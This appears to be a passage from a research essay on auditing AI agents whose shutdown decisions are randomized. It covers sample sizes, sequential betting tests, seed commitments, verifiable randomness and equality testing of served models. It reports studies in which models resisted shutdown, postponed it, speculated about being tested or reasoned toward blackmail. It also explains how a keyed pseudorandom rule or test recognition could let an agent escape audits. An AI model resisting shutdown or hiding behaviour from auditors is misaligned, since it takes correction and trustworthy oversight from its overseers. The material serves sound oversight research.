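If the agent deletes the ledger even once, the claim that it never does so is false. If the overseer then wants to show only that the deletion rate is below 1 in 10,000, that one deletion raises the number of episodes needed to about 47,000.

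One agent working every night would take two years to supply 738 episodes and 82 years to supply 30,000. A thousand copies could supply 30,000 in a month, but only if they choose independently. If they all follow a shared signal, a month of records contains just 30 independent choices, and if the act never appears in those records, an overseer can conclude only that it happens on fewer than about one night in ten.

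### Stopping an audit early

An overseer who checks the results every morning will want to stop as soon as something looks wrong, but ordinary significance tests don't allow this. With a 5% test and ten evenly spaced looks at the data, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that with continuous checking a false alarm is eventually certain.

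The overseer can treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the overseer starts with an imaginary $1 and suspects that the agent stops on 60% of nights instead of the declared 50%. The overseer multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each stop and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each night of work. If the declaration is true, the bet is fair and the expected amount stays at $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, because otherwise a bettor who quit at $20 would profit on average from a fair game. The overseer can therefore check the total every morning and reject the declaration if it ever reaches $20.

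If the agent stops on 60% of nights, the betting test takes about 150 nights on average to detect the deviation. A test of fixed length would need about 265 nights for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the agent stops on 90% of nights, the betting test takes about three weeks. But if the true rate is 55%, the money doesn't grow, because the bets are too large for that deviation. Smaller bets, with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, would detect it in about 600 nights. The overseer may also change the bets in response to earlier results, as long as each bet is placed before the night it concerns.

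The 3/n rule is also a bet of this kind, so daily checking does no harm. To test whether an act happens in at least 1 in 10,000 episodes, the overseer starts with $1, multiplies it by 1/0.9999 after every clean episode, and loses everything if the act occurs. The money reaches $20 after 29,956 clean episodes.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies the betting method to changes in a model's behavior. Zhou and colleagues use it to search for hidden weaknesses, with the auditor choosing each case based on earlier ones. An agent could stop on half of all nights but never when the accounts are large. An auditor who suspects this can concentrate on large accounts, and some of the tests by Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence that the agent has no such weakness only to the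 extent that the auditor would have found one.

### The order of the options

In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues reran their language-model experiments with the options in random order, because option order had partly caused some of their earlier results. Neutrality scores were lower than in April, but the new experiments also used larger models and had them reason briefly before answering, so the drop doesn't show how much of the April score came from option order.

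If an experimenter shuffles the options and pools the results from the two orders, a model that always picks the first option gets a perfect entropy score of 1 bit, although its entropy within each order is 0.

The number of answers also matters. In the October experiments, each model gave eight answers to each of 500 prompts, four in each of two orders. For each prompt, Cullen and colleagues calculated the entropy of the eight choices, and then they averaged over prompts. Eight tosses of a fair coin come out exactly four and four only 27% of the time, and any other split has an entropy below 1. Weighting each possible split by its probability gives

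(16 × 0.544 + 56 × 0.811 + 112 × 0.954 + 70 × 1)/256 ≈ 0.902 bits.

The terms correspond to splits of 1–7, 2–6, 3–5 and 4–4, and an 8–0 split adds nothing.

| How the model chooses | True entropy within each order | True entropy, orders pooled | Average measured from eight pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the earlier shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first option | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The first option 75% of the time | 0.81 | 1 | 0.93 |
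| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

With this method, a deterministic model that follows the order of the options scores better than a model that chooses at random.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but don't correct the scores for it, so their models look less random than they are. If Granite, the lowest-scoring model, used the same odds for every prompt, correcting for the bias would change its apparent split from 17–83 to about 22–78. gpt-oss-20b's score of 0.880 is close to what a fair coin would get. Reducing the bias to 0.01 bits would take about 70 answers per prompt.

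To check for order effects, they compared the entropy of four answers given with the options in one order to the entropy of four answers split evenly between the two orders. Both estimates use four answers, so they have the same bias. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the first estimate and 1 on the second, while a fair coin would average 0.78 on both. The DReST-trained models had single-order estimates between 0.36 and 0.78, and the two estimates differed by at most 0.06 for Granite and 0.04 for the others. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.07 in a single order.

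This is good evidence that the trained models' choices are mostly random, but it doesn't rule out a mild order effect. The main test lists four options, two of them good, in two random orders. If the two orders are independent, the same good option comes before the other in both about half the time, and the comparison can't detect a tendency to choose the earlier one on those prompts. A model that chose the earlier good option two times in three, but was otherwise unbiased, would show an average gap of about 0.06, the same as Granite's. Its choices within each order would still have an entropy of 0.92 bits. Reversing the order of the two good options for every prompt would make the check more sensitive.

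### Rules that no outside test can detect

Option order was easy to check once someone thought of it. More generally, an agent's choice may depend on some feature of the situation that nobody has thought to examine.

The best outside test is to repeat an identical input. If the agent's action is a fixed function of what it can observe, it will do the same thing every time. A fair coin gives six identical results in a row only 3% of the time, so a few repeats are enough to tell a deterministic rule from a fair coin. But everything the agent can observe has to be identical, including the date, the clock and any memory of earlier runs. In live operation, the accounting agent's inputs are never identical from one night to another.

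If no input ever repeats, there is a statistical limit on what the overseer can learn from an agent's record. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies this case for a yes-or-no outcome whose probability can depend on the input in any way. Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin each night to decide whether to stop, and another follows an endless list written in advance by tossing a coin for every possible night. Their records have the same statistics, but on any given night the first agent stops with probability one half and the second with probability 0 or 1.

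Barber proves that, as a result, any method that gives valid 95% confidence intervals under every possible rule must give very wide ones. For a fair coin, the average width is at least 0.95, however large the sample. A method that returned the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, and nothing otherwise, would do just as well. The overseer can still estimate the overall frequency of stopping, but estimating the odds on a particular night requires an assumption about the rule, such as that similar nights have similar odds.

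An agent couldn't store an endless list, but it could use a pseudorandom function, which combines an input with a secret key and returns a number that looks random. The agent could apply the function to the date and the invoices, and stop if the result is odd. For a probability of 5/9, it could check whether the result is below 5/9 of the largest possible value. By definition, no efficient algorithm without the key can do more than negligibly better than guessing at whether the results are truly random, even if it chooses the inputs. An efficient audit that could tell this agent from one that flips a coin, without having the key, would therefore break the function's security.

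The result holds only for efficient tests. An auditor with unlimited computing power could try every possible 128-bit key against 200 nights of records, and almost certainly only the right one would fit, but no real auditor can do this. The result also assumes that secure pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

Researchers already design language models that use hidden keys to mark their text as machine-written. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) requires that no efficient tester can tell marked text from the model's ordinary output, even if the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. Since the tester may also repeat a prompt, a model that meets this requirement must vary its answers just as an unmarked one would, so the repeat test fails too. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, adds that such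 secrecy is impossible against a tester with unlimited computing power.

Outsiders can't predict the agent whether it uses a coin or a secret key, so for many purposes the difference is harmless. It matters if someone who holds the key could use it to choose the nights on which the agent stops. To rule that out, an overseer has to inspect the agent's internals.

### What access to the model adds

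An overseer who has the agent's source code can see whether its decision comes from a random number generator or from the invoices. The overseer can also rerun the agent, changing only the seed and then only the input.

Language models don't have a readable decision rule, but someone with a model's weights (the numbers that define it) can calculate the probability of each next token directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of answers. Some providers also report these probabilities to users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use them to monitor a model for changes. The method repeatedly requests a single token of output and averages its reported log probability. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

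This works less well for a model that reasons before it answers. Its reasoning may already have determined the decision by the time it writes it, so the final token could have a probability near 1 even if the model stops in half of all runs. In that case, the overseer still has to sample many complete runs.

A shared seed allows a much stricter test. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) recompute a model's output with a trusted copy of the weights. At each step, a common sampling method adds seeded random noise to the model's scores for all possible tokens and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the seed can add the same noise and check whether the result is the same token. Rounding differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, but over 98% of tokens agree. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detects a provider that has compressed the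 weights to 4 bits each.

A test that checks only the distribution is easier to cheat than one that fixes the seed. Karvonen and colleagues show that a provider can pass one simple distribution test with the wrong model by adjusting the temperature until the average is right. When the seed is fixed, the provider has to get almost every token right. But this method requires the weights and the provider's sampling procedure, and it shows only that the output follows from the seed, not that the seed was chosen fairly.

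### Shutdown studies as estimates of a rate

The best-known experiments on shutdown measure how often a model obeys, and the same arithmetic applies to them. In a study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems, running a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

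These rates changed sharply with the instructions. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer version of the instruction left Grok 4 at 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" brought it down to 2%. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's message.

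In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda followed up on earlier reports of these experiments with a similar setup and a stricter measure. They counted a model as complying only if its next action was to run the shutdown command. A model that first looked around or tried to save its answers failed, even if it never touched the shutdown script. The table's last column shows 95% ranges calculated from their sample sizes.

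| Model and instructions | Runs | Complied at once | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advance warning | 1,000 | 7% | 5–9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told in advance to allow shutdown | 1,000 | 84% | 82–86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told that shutdown comes before the task | 1,000 | 100% | Above 99.7% |
| o3 and o4-mini, told that shutdown comes before the task | 500 each | 100% | Above 99.4% |

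Compliance stayed at 100% when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced. It was also 100% under the original instructions when the shutdown came after the model finished the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that conflicting instructions explain the behavior better than a drive for self-preservation. A commenter replied that the models may well recognize that avoiding shutdown helps them finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The rates fit both accounts, because both predict resistance when the instructions are unclear and obedience when they are clear.

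They also allow that a larger sample might reveal some resistance. By the 3/n rule, even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 400. Smaller studies give less precise estimates. A replication published by BlueDot found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 22%.

The count of runs can also overstate the evidence. Biyani and colleagues drew their 63,000 tests from 150 tasks and recorded sessions. Because results from the same task may be similar, they calculate their margins of error by resampling whole tasks. That is the right approach, but it doesn't work when a model never fails, because resampling can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. Grok 4.6 never failed in one set of 300 tests on 50 tasks, and the reported interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. The true failure rate could be as high as 1% if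 the results are independent, and nearly 6% if all six tests on a task always turn out the same way.

An average can also hide large differences between situations. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 6.1% of tests on recorded developer sessions, but in 18.2% of the tests where the request was simply to stop now. On command-line tasks, its failure rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% when it had no way to verify who had sent the request, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%. A declared distribution therefore means little unless the developer also states which situations it covers.

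### Checking that the model is still the same

An audit of 30,000 episodes takes too much work to repeat every week. Overseers can do less work by auditing the agent thoroughly once, keeping a record of its answers, and later testing whether new answers come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for people who use a language model through a company's servers and can't see what runs there. They collect answers to the same prompts from the server and from a trusted copy, and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They conclude that the distributions differ if answers from the same source match each other more closely than answers from different sources, by more than chance would explain. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked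 models, meaning that it typically detected the change about three times in four. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. At their 5% threshold, one or two false alarms would be normal if all 31 services ran the original models.

Newer methods use short answers, which makes them more like an audit of a coin flip:

- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick a letter, number or color from a list. Models have distinctive favorites, so five such questions and 250 requests usually reveal a substitution, for less than five cents in the cases they priced.
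- *AgentProv* (2026) records which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, on the theory that a provider's added instructions will affect this less than they affect its wording.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters its answers. Monitoring only those inputs cuts the cost to a thirtieth of that of the next cheapest method that sees only the output.

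These tests can show that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. Miao and colleagues find that altered settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the right one. A test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless the sample was large enough to reveal the changes that matter. With fifty nights of the accounting agent's records, an overseer has only about a one-in-four chance of noticing that the agent's coin now lands on "stop" 60% of the time.

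### When the agent can recognize a test

Every method here assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. If the agent can tell when it is being tested, 30,000 clean episodes put an upper bound only on its rate of misconduct in tests.

Miao and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could recognize their questions and send only those to the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a provider that behaves honestly at a temperature of zero, where checking is easiest, and cheats at every other setting. A person has to plan such cheating, but a capable model might detect a test on its own. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a model to review Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply at once. In 89% of those runs that included an advance warning, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

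More realistic tests reduce the problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts based on standard benchmarks averaged 0.95 or higher. Those based on recorded developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 average for transcripts from actual use. This is encouraging, but the judges may miss clues that the tested model would notice. These tests also begin when the request arrives, so they would not catch an agent that talked its operator out of sending one.

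An overseer can avoid the assumption by auditing a random sample of real episodes, chosen after they are over. The agent then has no separate test to recognize, and the results apply to deployment as long as the agent and its circumstances stay the same. This works for the accounting agent's coin because an unfair coin does little harm in the two years it takes to collect 738 nights. Auditing afterward is unsuitable for acts such as deleting the ledger or disabling the shutdown button, since the overseer would learn about the first one only after it had happened.

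## What a single episode can show

A single contrary act refutes the claim that an agent always does the same thing. Suppose a developer declares that the accounting agent always finishes the accounts unless someone presses the button. If the agent is off one morning and no one pressed the button, the declaration is false. If the developer instead declares that the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to finish or switch off, a single episode can't disprove this, because the declaration allows both outcomes.

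### Likelihood ratios

An overseer can still ask how strongly one episode favors one hypothesis over another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the outcome under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. An agent that always continues does so with probability 1, and an agent with a fair coin does so with probability ½, so one "continue" favors "always continues" over the coin by 2 to 1. If the nights are independent, the ratios multiply, and ten in a row favor it by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. A single stop then reduces the ratio to zero, because an agent that always continues never stops. (The multipliers in the betting test are also likelihood ratios: 1.2 is 0.6 divided by 0.5.)

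The overseer's conclusion should also depend on their prior beliefs. An overseer who had read the agent's code and initially thought the coin 1,000 times as likely as the alternative would consider the two hypotheses about equally likely after ten nights of work.

It also matters that someone could have proposed the rule "always continues" in advance. Under a fair coin, every sequence of ten results has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a rule invented afterward to match any record makes that record 1,024 times as likely as the coin does. But there are 1,024 such rules, one for each possible record, and the results of ten nights rule out all but one. An overseer who considered all the rules equally likely beforehand has learned nothing about whether the agent uses a coin.

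Random choice also hides breakdowns. Suppose a fault keeps the agent from running on one night in 100. If the agent is designed to run every night, an unexplained shutdown always means a fault. If it is designed to toss a fair coin, it is off on 50.5% of nights, and overseers who investigated every unexplained shutdown would find a fault only about 2% of the time.

### The paperclip agent in a single episode

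In the four-action paperclip game, Taylor and Olah's rule requires the agent to shut down at once in half of its episodes and to make ten paperclips in the rest. A reviewer of a single episode therefore sees either an agent that stopped before doing any work, although nobody had asked it to, or one that kept working until people pressed the button. Both look like failures, and a checklist that flags unrequested stops and work that people had to interrupt would flag every episode of an agent that follows its objective perfectly.

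An agent that destroys the button and makes nine paperclips would pass the same checklist, because it never stops without a request and nobody presses its button. Reviewers who reward episodes that look good would therefore favor tampering, unless they also check that the button still works.

Overseers have reason to dislike both outcomes, since each is worth 0 by the agent's own utility function. They could reasonably decide that an agent with this objective isn't worth running, but that is a judgment about the policy, and they could have made it before the first episode. If they instead retrain the agent after each disappointing episode, they will push it toward always working or always stopping, and neither is stable under its objective.

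### Keeping forbidden acts outside the support

The declared policy should assign a probability of exactly zero to acts that overseers can't tolerate even once, such as disabling the shutdown button. A single occurrence then shows that the agent isn't following the policy, and the overseers can respond without collecting a sample. The agent should randomize only between acts that would be acceptable on any occasion. Checking whether it chooses them at the right frequencies requires a longer audit.

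Ignoring a press should count as a forbidden act. The designs that randomize do so only before the press, so one failure to stop after a genuine press shows that something is wrong.

| Claim about the agent | Can one episode refute it? | Can one episode establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| It never disables the button | Yes | No |
| It always stops after a genuine press | Yes | No |
| It stops on half of all nights | No | No |
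| Last night's action followed from the recorded seed | Yes | Yes |

If the developer promises only that the agent deletes the ledger in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes, rather than never, one deletion doesn't contradict the promise. It can still be informative, because an agent that deletes the ledger in 1 in 100 episodes is 100 times as likely to delete it in any given episode as an agent at the promised limit.

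A language model rarely gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so something else has to enforce the ban. Many sampling programs discard improbable tokens before they draw. Karvonen and colleagues keep at most the 50 most probable tokens, and of those only enough to cover 95% of the probability. When they check a provider's output, they apply the same rule about support to individual tokens, giving an infinitely bad score to any token that this filter should have removed. In practice, they cap the score so that rare outliers don't dominate the result.

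Filtering tokens doesn't reliably prevent an action, because a model can write a command to delete a ledger using only common tokens. Withholding permission is safer. If the agent's user account can't delete files and the access controls work, the probability of a deletion is zero whatever the model writes.

### Running the same moment again

An overseer puzzled by one outcome can use resampling, which means restarting the agent many times from just before the decision and counting how often it makes each choice. With 100 runs, the overseer can estimate the probability that the agent stops at that point to within about ten percentage points. Each run needs a new random seed, but everything the agent can observe must stay the same. If the saved state includes the old seed, all 100 runs will repeat the original result, and the overseer will wrongly conclude that the agent follows a fixed rule.

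Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one sample is not enough to explain what a reasoning model does. They used a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models, then restarted the model 100 times at each sentence of its reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Anyone who read only one such run would probably conclude that the model was trying to protect itself.

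Resampling suggests, however, that the model's statements about self-preservation had little effect on the outcome. An idea removed at one point in the reasoning often returns a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it no longer came back. Statements about self-preservation took only about one to four attempts to remove, fewer than any other type of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of about two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle, had larger effects.

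This is good evidence that the stated reason doesn't cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence that self-preservation plays no part. Resampling removes only what the model wrote, and Macar and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can depend on information it never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer, and selected 40 runs where it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the rate usually rose gradually. A reasoning model may therefore have no single moment that corresponds to a coin toss, but resampling from successive points can show how the odds change.

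Writing a new sentence into the reasoning by hand is a poor substitute for resampling. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced during resampling had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant. On eight prompts that they selected because the answers varied, it answered yes in 46% of runs on average. An applicant who received one "no" would have learned very little about how the model rated the résumé.

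### Adding a shutdown request to a recorded session

Recorded sessions can also show what an agent would have done if it had been told to stop. In their ShutdownMod tests, Biyani and colleagues cut off the recording where the shutdown request arrives. The model can then stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. The test blocks any other command the model issues, so real files are unaffected.

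The 63,000 tests come from 100 programming benchmark tasks (50 each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and 50 recorded sessions of developers at work. Each model received six differently worded requests at ten points in every session. The requests ranged from a plain "Stop now, please" to a warning that the agent had almost used up its budget.

Individual responses are easy to misread. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the failures that Biyani and colleagues could classify came from models that accepted the request but chose "postpone", without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. Only 17% of failures on the SWE-bench benchmark and 29% on Terminal-Bench involved a formal refusal or postponement. A monitor that looked only for these would have missed the other failures, in most of which the model carried on with the task.

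Some models gave reasons for their actions. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown, giving the reason that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". But the blackmail experiments show that a stated reason may not be the cause of the behavior, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat these explanations as evidence of motive.

The tests cover many situations but usually include only one response from each model in each. The overall failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 3.6%. That could mean models fail 3.6% of the time in every situation, or that they always fail in 3.6% of situations and never in the rest. Repeating each failed test 20 times would help distinguish these. In the first case, about half of the repeated tests would produce no further failures, while in the second all 20 runs would fail. If a model always fails in a situation, developers have something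 specific to fix.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, since failure rates depended on the situation. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a session to 6.1% near the end. In the developer sessions, Kimi failed 7.4% of tests when the request mentioned a production emergency, compared with 1.8% overall.

An agent can also stop because an outsider tricked it. Biyani and colleagues hid a fake shutdown order in files and query results that the models read while working, and this time the models had no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. An overseer who finds that the accounting agent has stopped may therefore need to check the invoices it read as well as the coin flip.

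### Making one draw checkable

Resampling estimates the probability of an outcome, but it can't show whether someone manipulated the original draw. A recorded seed that reproduces the action doesn't rule out manipulation either, because someone who wants the agent to stop could try several seeds and record only one that makes it stop. If each seed has a 50% chance of stopping the agent, five tries will turn up at least one that works about 97% of the time.

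A commitment prevents anyone from changing the seed afterward. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before the night begins and reveals the seed in the morning. In practice, nobody can work out the seed from the fingerprint or find another seed that matches it. The seed has to be long and random, or an outsider could guess it and check the guess against the fingerprint.

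Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes computer scientist Ed Felten's version of this idea for airport security. Each morning, the agency commits to a secret random value, as if sealing it in an envelope. At the end of the day, the public can open the envelope and check that officials chose people fairly for extra screening. With the commitment alone, the agency could still pick a convenient value before sealing it. To prevent this, it can combine the sealed value with a later number it doesn't control, such as a public dice roll.

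If one seed has to last for many nights, revealing it after the first would let anyone predict the rest. *Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) offers a solution. The owner of an ordinary pseudorandom function could report a false result undetected, because nobody else can compute the function without its secret key. A verifiable random function adds a public key, so the owner can publish any result with a proof that others can check against that key. The owner can prove only one result per input, even with a dishonestly chosen public key, and nobody else can predict results the owner hasn't yet published.

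If the accounting agent used such a function instead of an ordinary one, it could publish a proof each morning. A client of the company could then check last night's draw without being able to predict tonight's.

The owner can still see results in advance, however, and could generate many keys before publishing one with convenient results. Getting the desired results on ten particular nights would take about 1,000 keys. Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues point out in *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* that the 1999 definition doesn't guarantee fairness when someone chooses keys maliciously. A newer definition, of "unbiasable" functions, addresses this.

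Another remedy is public randomness from a randomness beacon, a network that publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) use a beacon that publishes every three seconds to stop the owner of a private dataset from handpicking the sample it shows to auditors. The owner first registers a commitment to the whole dataset with several independent servers, and a beacon value published a few seconds later determines the sample.

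The accounting agent's developer could similarly register the program, the odds and the night's inputs, then use a later beacon value to determine whether the agent works that night. The draw should also depend on the branch's name, because otherwise all 1,000 copies would get the same result.

Even this would fail if the draw could be repeated in secret. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, ten of 1,000 items are bad and the owner must reveal a random 10%. One draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but an owner who can make five draws and show only the best one escapes detection 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore fix a name for each draw in advance and have the servers refuse a second commitment under the same name. A draw without a complete record fails the audit, so the owner can't abandon an unwelcome result. For the accounting agent, the name could be the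 branch and the date.

| Method | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded seed | Claiming an action that the seed doesn't produce | Trying many seeds and recording one |
| Seed committed in advance | Changing the seed afterward | Choosing a convenient seed beforehand |
| Verifiable random function | Reporting a false result | Choosing a convenient key |
| Commitment followed by a beacon value | Choosing or predicting the result | Repeating or hiding draws, unless each has a fixed name |

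### Repeating a language model's computation

These methods rely on the agent taking the same action when it is rerun with the same seed and inputs. This is easy to ensure for a short program that tosses a coin, but a language model's output can change with the load on the server. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, Thinking Machines' research blog, Horace He identified varying load as the main cause of differences between reruns. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the problem also affects models that run on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips.

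Small differences quickly make an ordinary rerun diverge from the recorded answer. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a 300-token answer would match completely only about 0.2% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by giving the model the recorded answer and checking each token given the recorded tokens before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest. The model can process all positions at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating the answer.

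The verification method is better at detecting errors in a provider's whole setup than a single altered decision. A wrong seed becomes clear after 100 to 500 tokens. But if a provider changed only the token that means "stop", the verifier would find one mismatch, which could also come from a harmless rounding difference.

The size of the mismatch can help the verifier tell whether rounding could explain it. If "stop" and "continue" are equally likely and the model samples at a temperature of 1, the seeded noise leaves their scores within 0.1 of each other in only 5% of draws. If rounding can't change the gap by more than 0.1, the verifier can tell which action the seed should have produced in the other 95%.

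Exact repetition would remove the doubt. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if, under a fixed model and setup, the same prompt and random state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores. The paper tested two configurations each of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, in modes meant to be deterministic. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed all 784 comparisons. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test.

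In its developers' tests, Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and computer-checked proofs support its design. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than either Vosti or vLLM in ordinary mode. *LLM-42* instead has the server recompute tokens after generating them and go back whenever they don't match.

Rerunning the model requires its weights, which a company may want to keep secret. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, produce cryptographic proofs that a customer can check without the weights. For one run of Llama 2 70B, they divided the computation into 163 parts and proved five of them. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. Two of the five were fixed and three were chosen at random, so a single false part among the other 161 had a 1.9% chance of being checked.

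The random selection has to depend on a value from outside the provider. In a test with GPT-2, a dishonest provider that could derive the selection from its own data could search for one that avoided the false parts, and each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds. The system also assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so it can't yet verify a random choice of token.

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by moving the draw out of the language model. An agent that follows Taylor and Olah's rule works out its odds and then needs a random number. A few lines of ordinary code can supply that number, and anyone can replay the draw. Overseers would still have to check how the agent arrived at the odds. This doesn't suit models trained with DReST, because their random choice comes from token sampling. If a separate program decided when to stop, its draws would provide no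 evidence about whether the model has a preference.

### What a verified draw leaves open

If all the checks succeed, the overseer knows that the declared program ran on the recorded inputs, that nobody could choose the random number, and that this number led to "stop". The overseer can then tell an intended stop from a breakdown, and no longer has to investigate 50 shutdowns to find one fault.

Each check has a limited scope. Qin and colleagues point out that a deterministic system can be consistently wrong. Lim and Yong note that a commitment identifies a particular set of weights, not the product name a company sells them under. A random sample can't reveal data the owner left out of the commitment, and verifying an agent's choice between working and stopping can't reveal what it did outside the recorded program.

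Most importantly, a verified draw doesn't show that the declared odds were acceptable. An agent that declares a probability of one half when its objective requires 5/9 would still pass verification. An agent that deleted the ledger could also pass if the developer had declared a 1% chance of deletion.

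## Who answers for a random outcome

Suppose an agent draws up the next day's operating-room schedule for a hospital. One night its random draw comes up "stop", and it switches itself off without being asked, leaving a third of the operations unscheduled. The logs show that the draw was not rigged, but this only partly settles who is responsible to a patient whose operation the hospital postpones.

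### Judging the procedure or the act

The hospital could defend the procedure by arguing that, before the draw, the designers had good reason to let the agent randomize, chose acceptable options and odds, and planned for either result. Or it could defend the act by arguing that stopping was right given what the agent knew at the time. Neither defense depends on how things turned out. If the surgeon fell ill the next morning, the patient would have lost the slot anyway, but the stop would be no more justified.

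If a night clerk finishes the schedule by hand in two hours whenever the agent stops, both defenses work, because stopping takes some staff time but harms no patient. If there is no clerk, and the agent knows that a patient who urgently needs surgery is still waiting for a slot, stopping is very hard to defend. The coin's result carries no information about the patient or about whether anyone wants the agent to stop, so everything the agent knew favored carrying on.

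The procedure might still be defensible. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the agent, and its coin delays 20 urgent operations a year. The only available agent without a coin would sometimes disable its own off-switch, which would delay 100 a year. The designers could then truthfully tell the patient that the coin was the best option they had, but this wouldn't excuse the hospital for having no clerk.

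The patient might reply that the agent should have ignored the coin that night. But under Taylor and Olah's rule, the agent has a reason to switch after every draw, so if it overrode the coin whenever it had a reason to, it would no longer follow the declared odds. Anyone who defends the procedure therefore also has to defend sticking to the result, even when it looks wrong.

### Lots among equal claims

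If two patients need the last operating slot equally urgently, the hospital can toss a coin, and neither patient can complain that the hospital overlooked a reason to choose them. The legal scholar Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, counts this among the best cases for a lottery, because several people have equally strong claims to something that can't be divided. The toss still gives unequal results to patients with equal claims. Samaha points out that a complaint about this is only about the time after the draw, since both patients had the same chance before it.

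A lottery is harder to justify when there are reasons to prefer some applicants. From 1960 to 1987, the US government used lotteries to distribute oil and gas leases on some of its land to applicants who paid a nominal fee. Many winners couldn't drill, so drilling companies had to find them and buy their leases. Samaha finds it hard to see why auctions wouldn't have been better.

The scheduling agent's coin flip is more like the lease lottery than the toss for the last slot. That toss decided between two people with equal claims, whereas the agent is choosing between working and stopping, and on most nights there is a good reason to finish the schedule.

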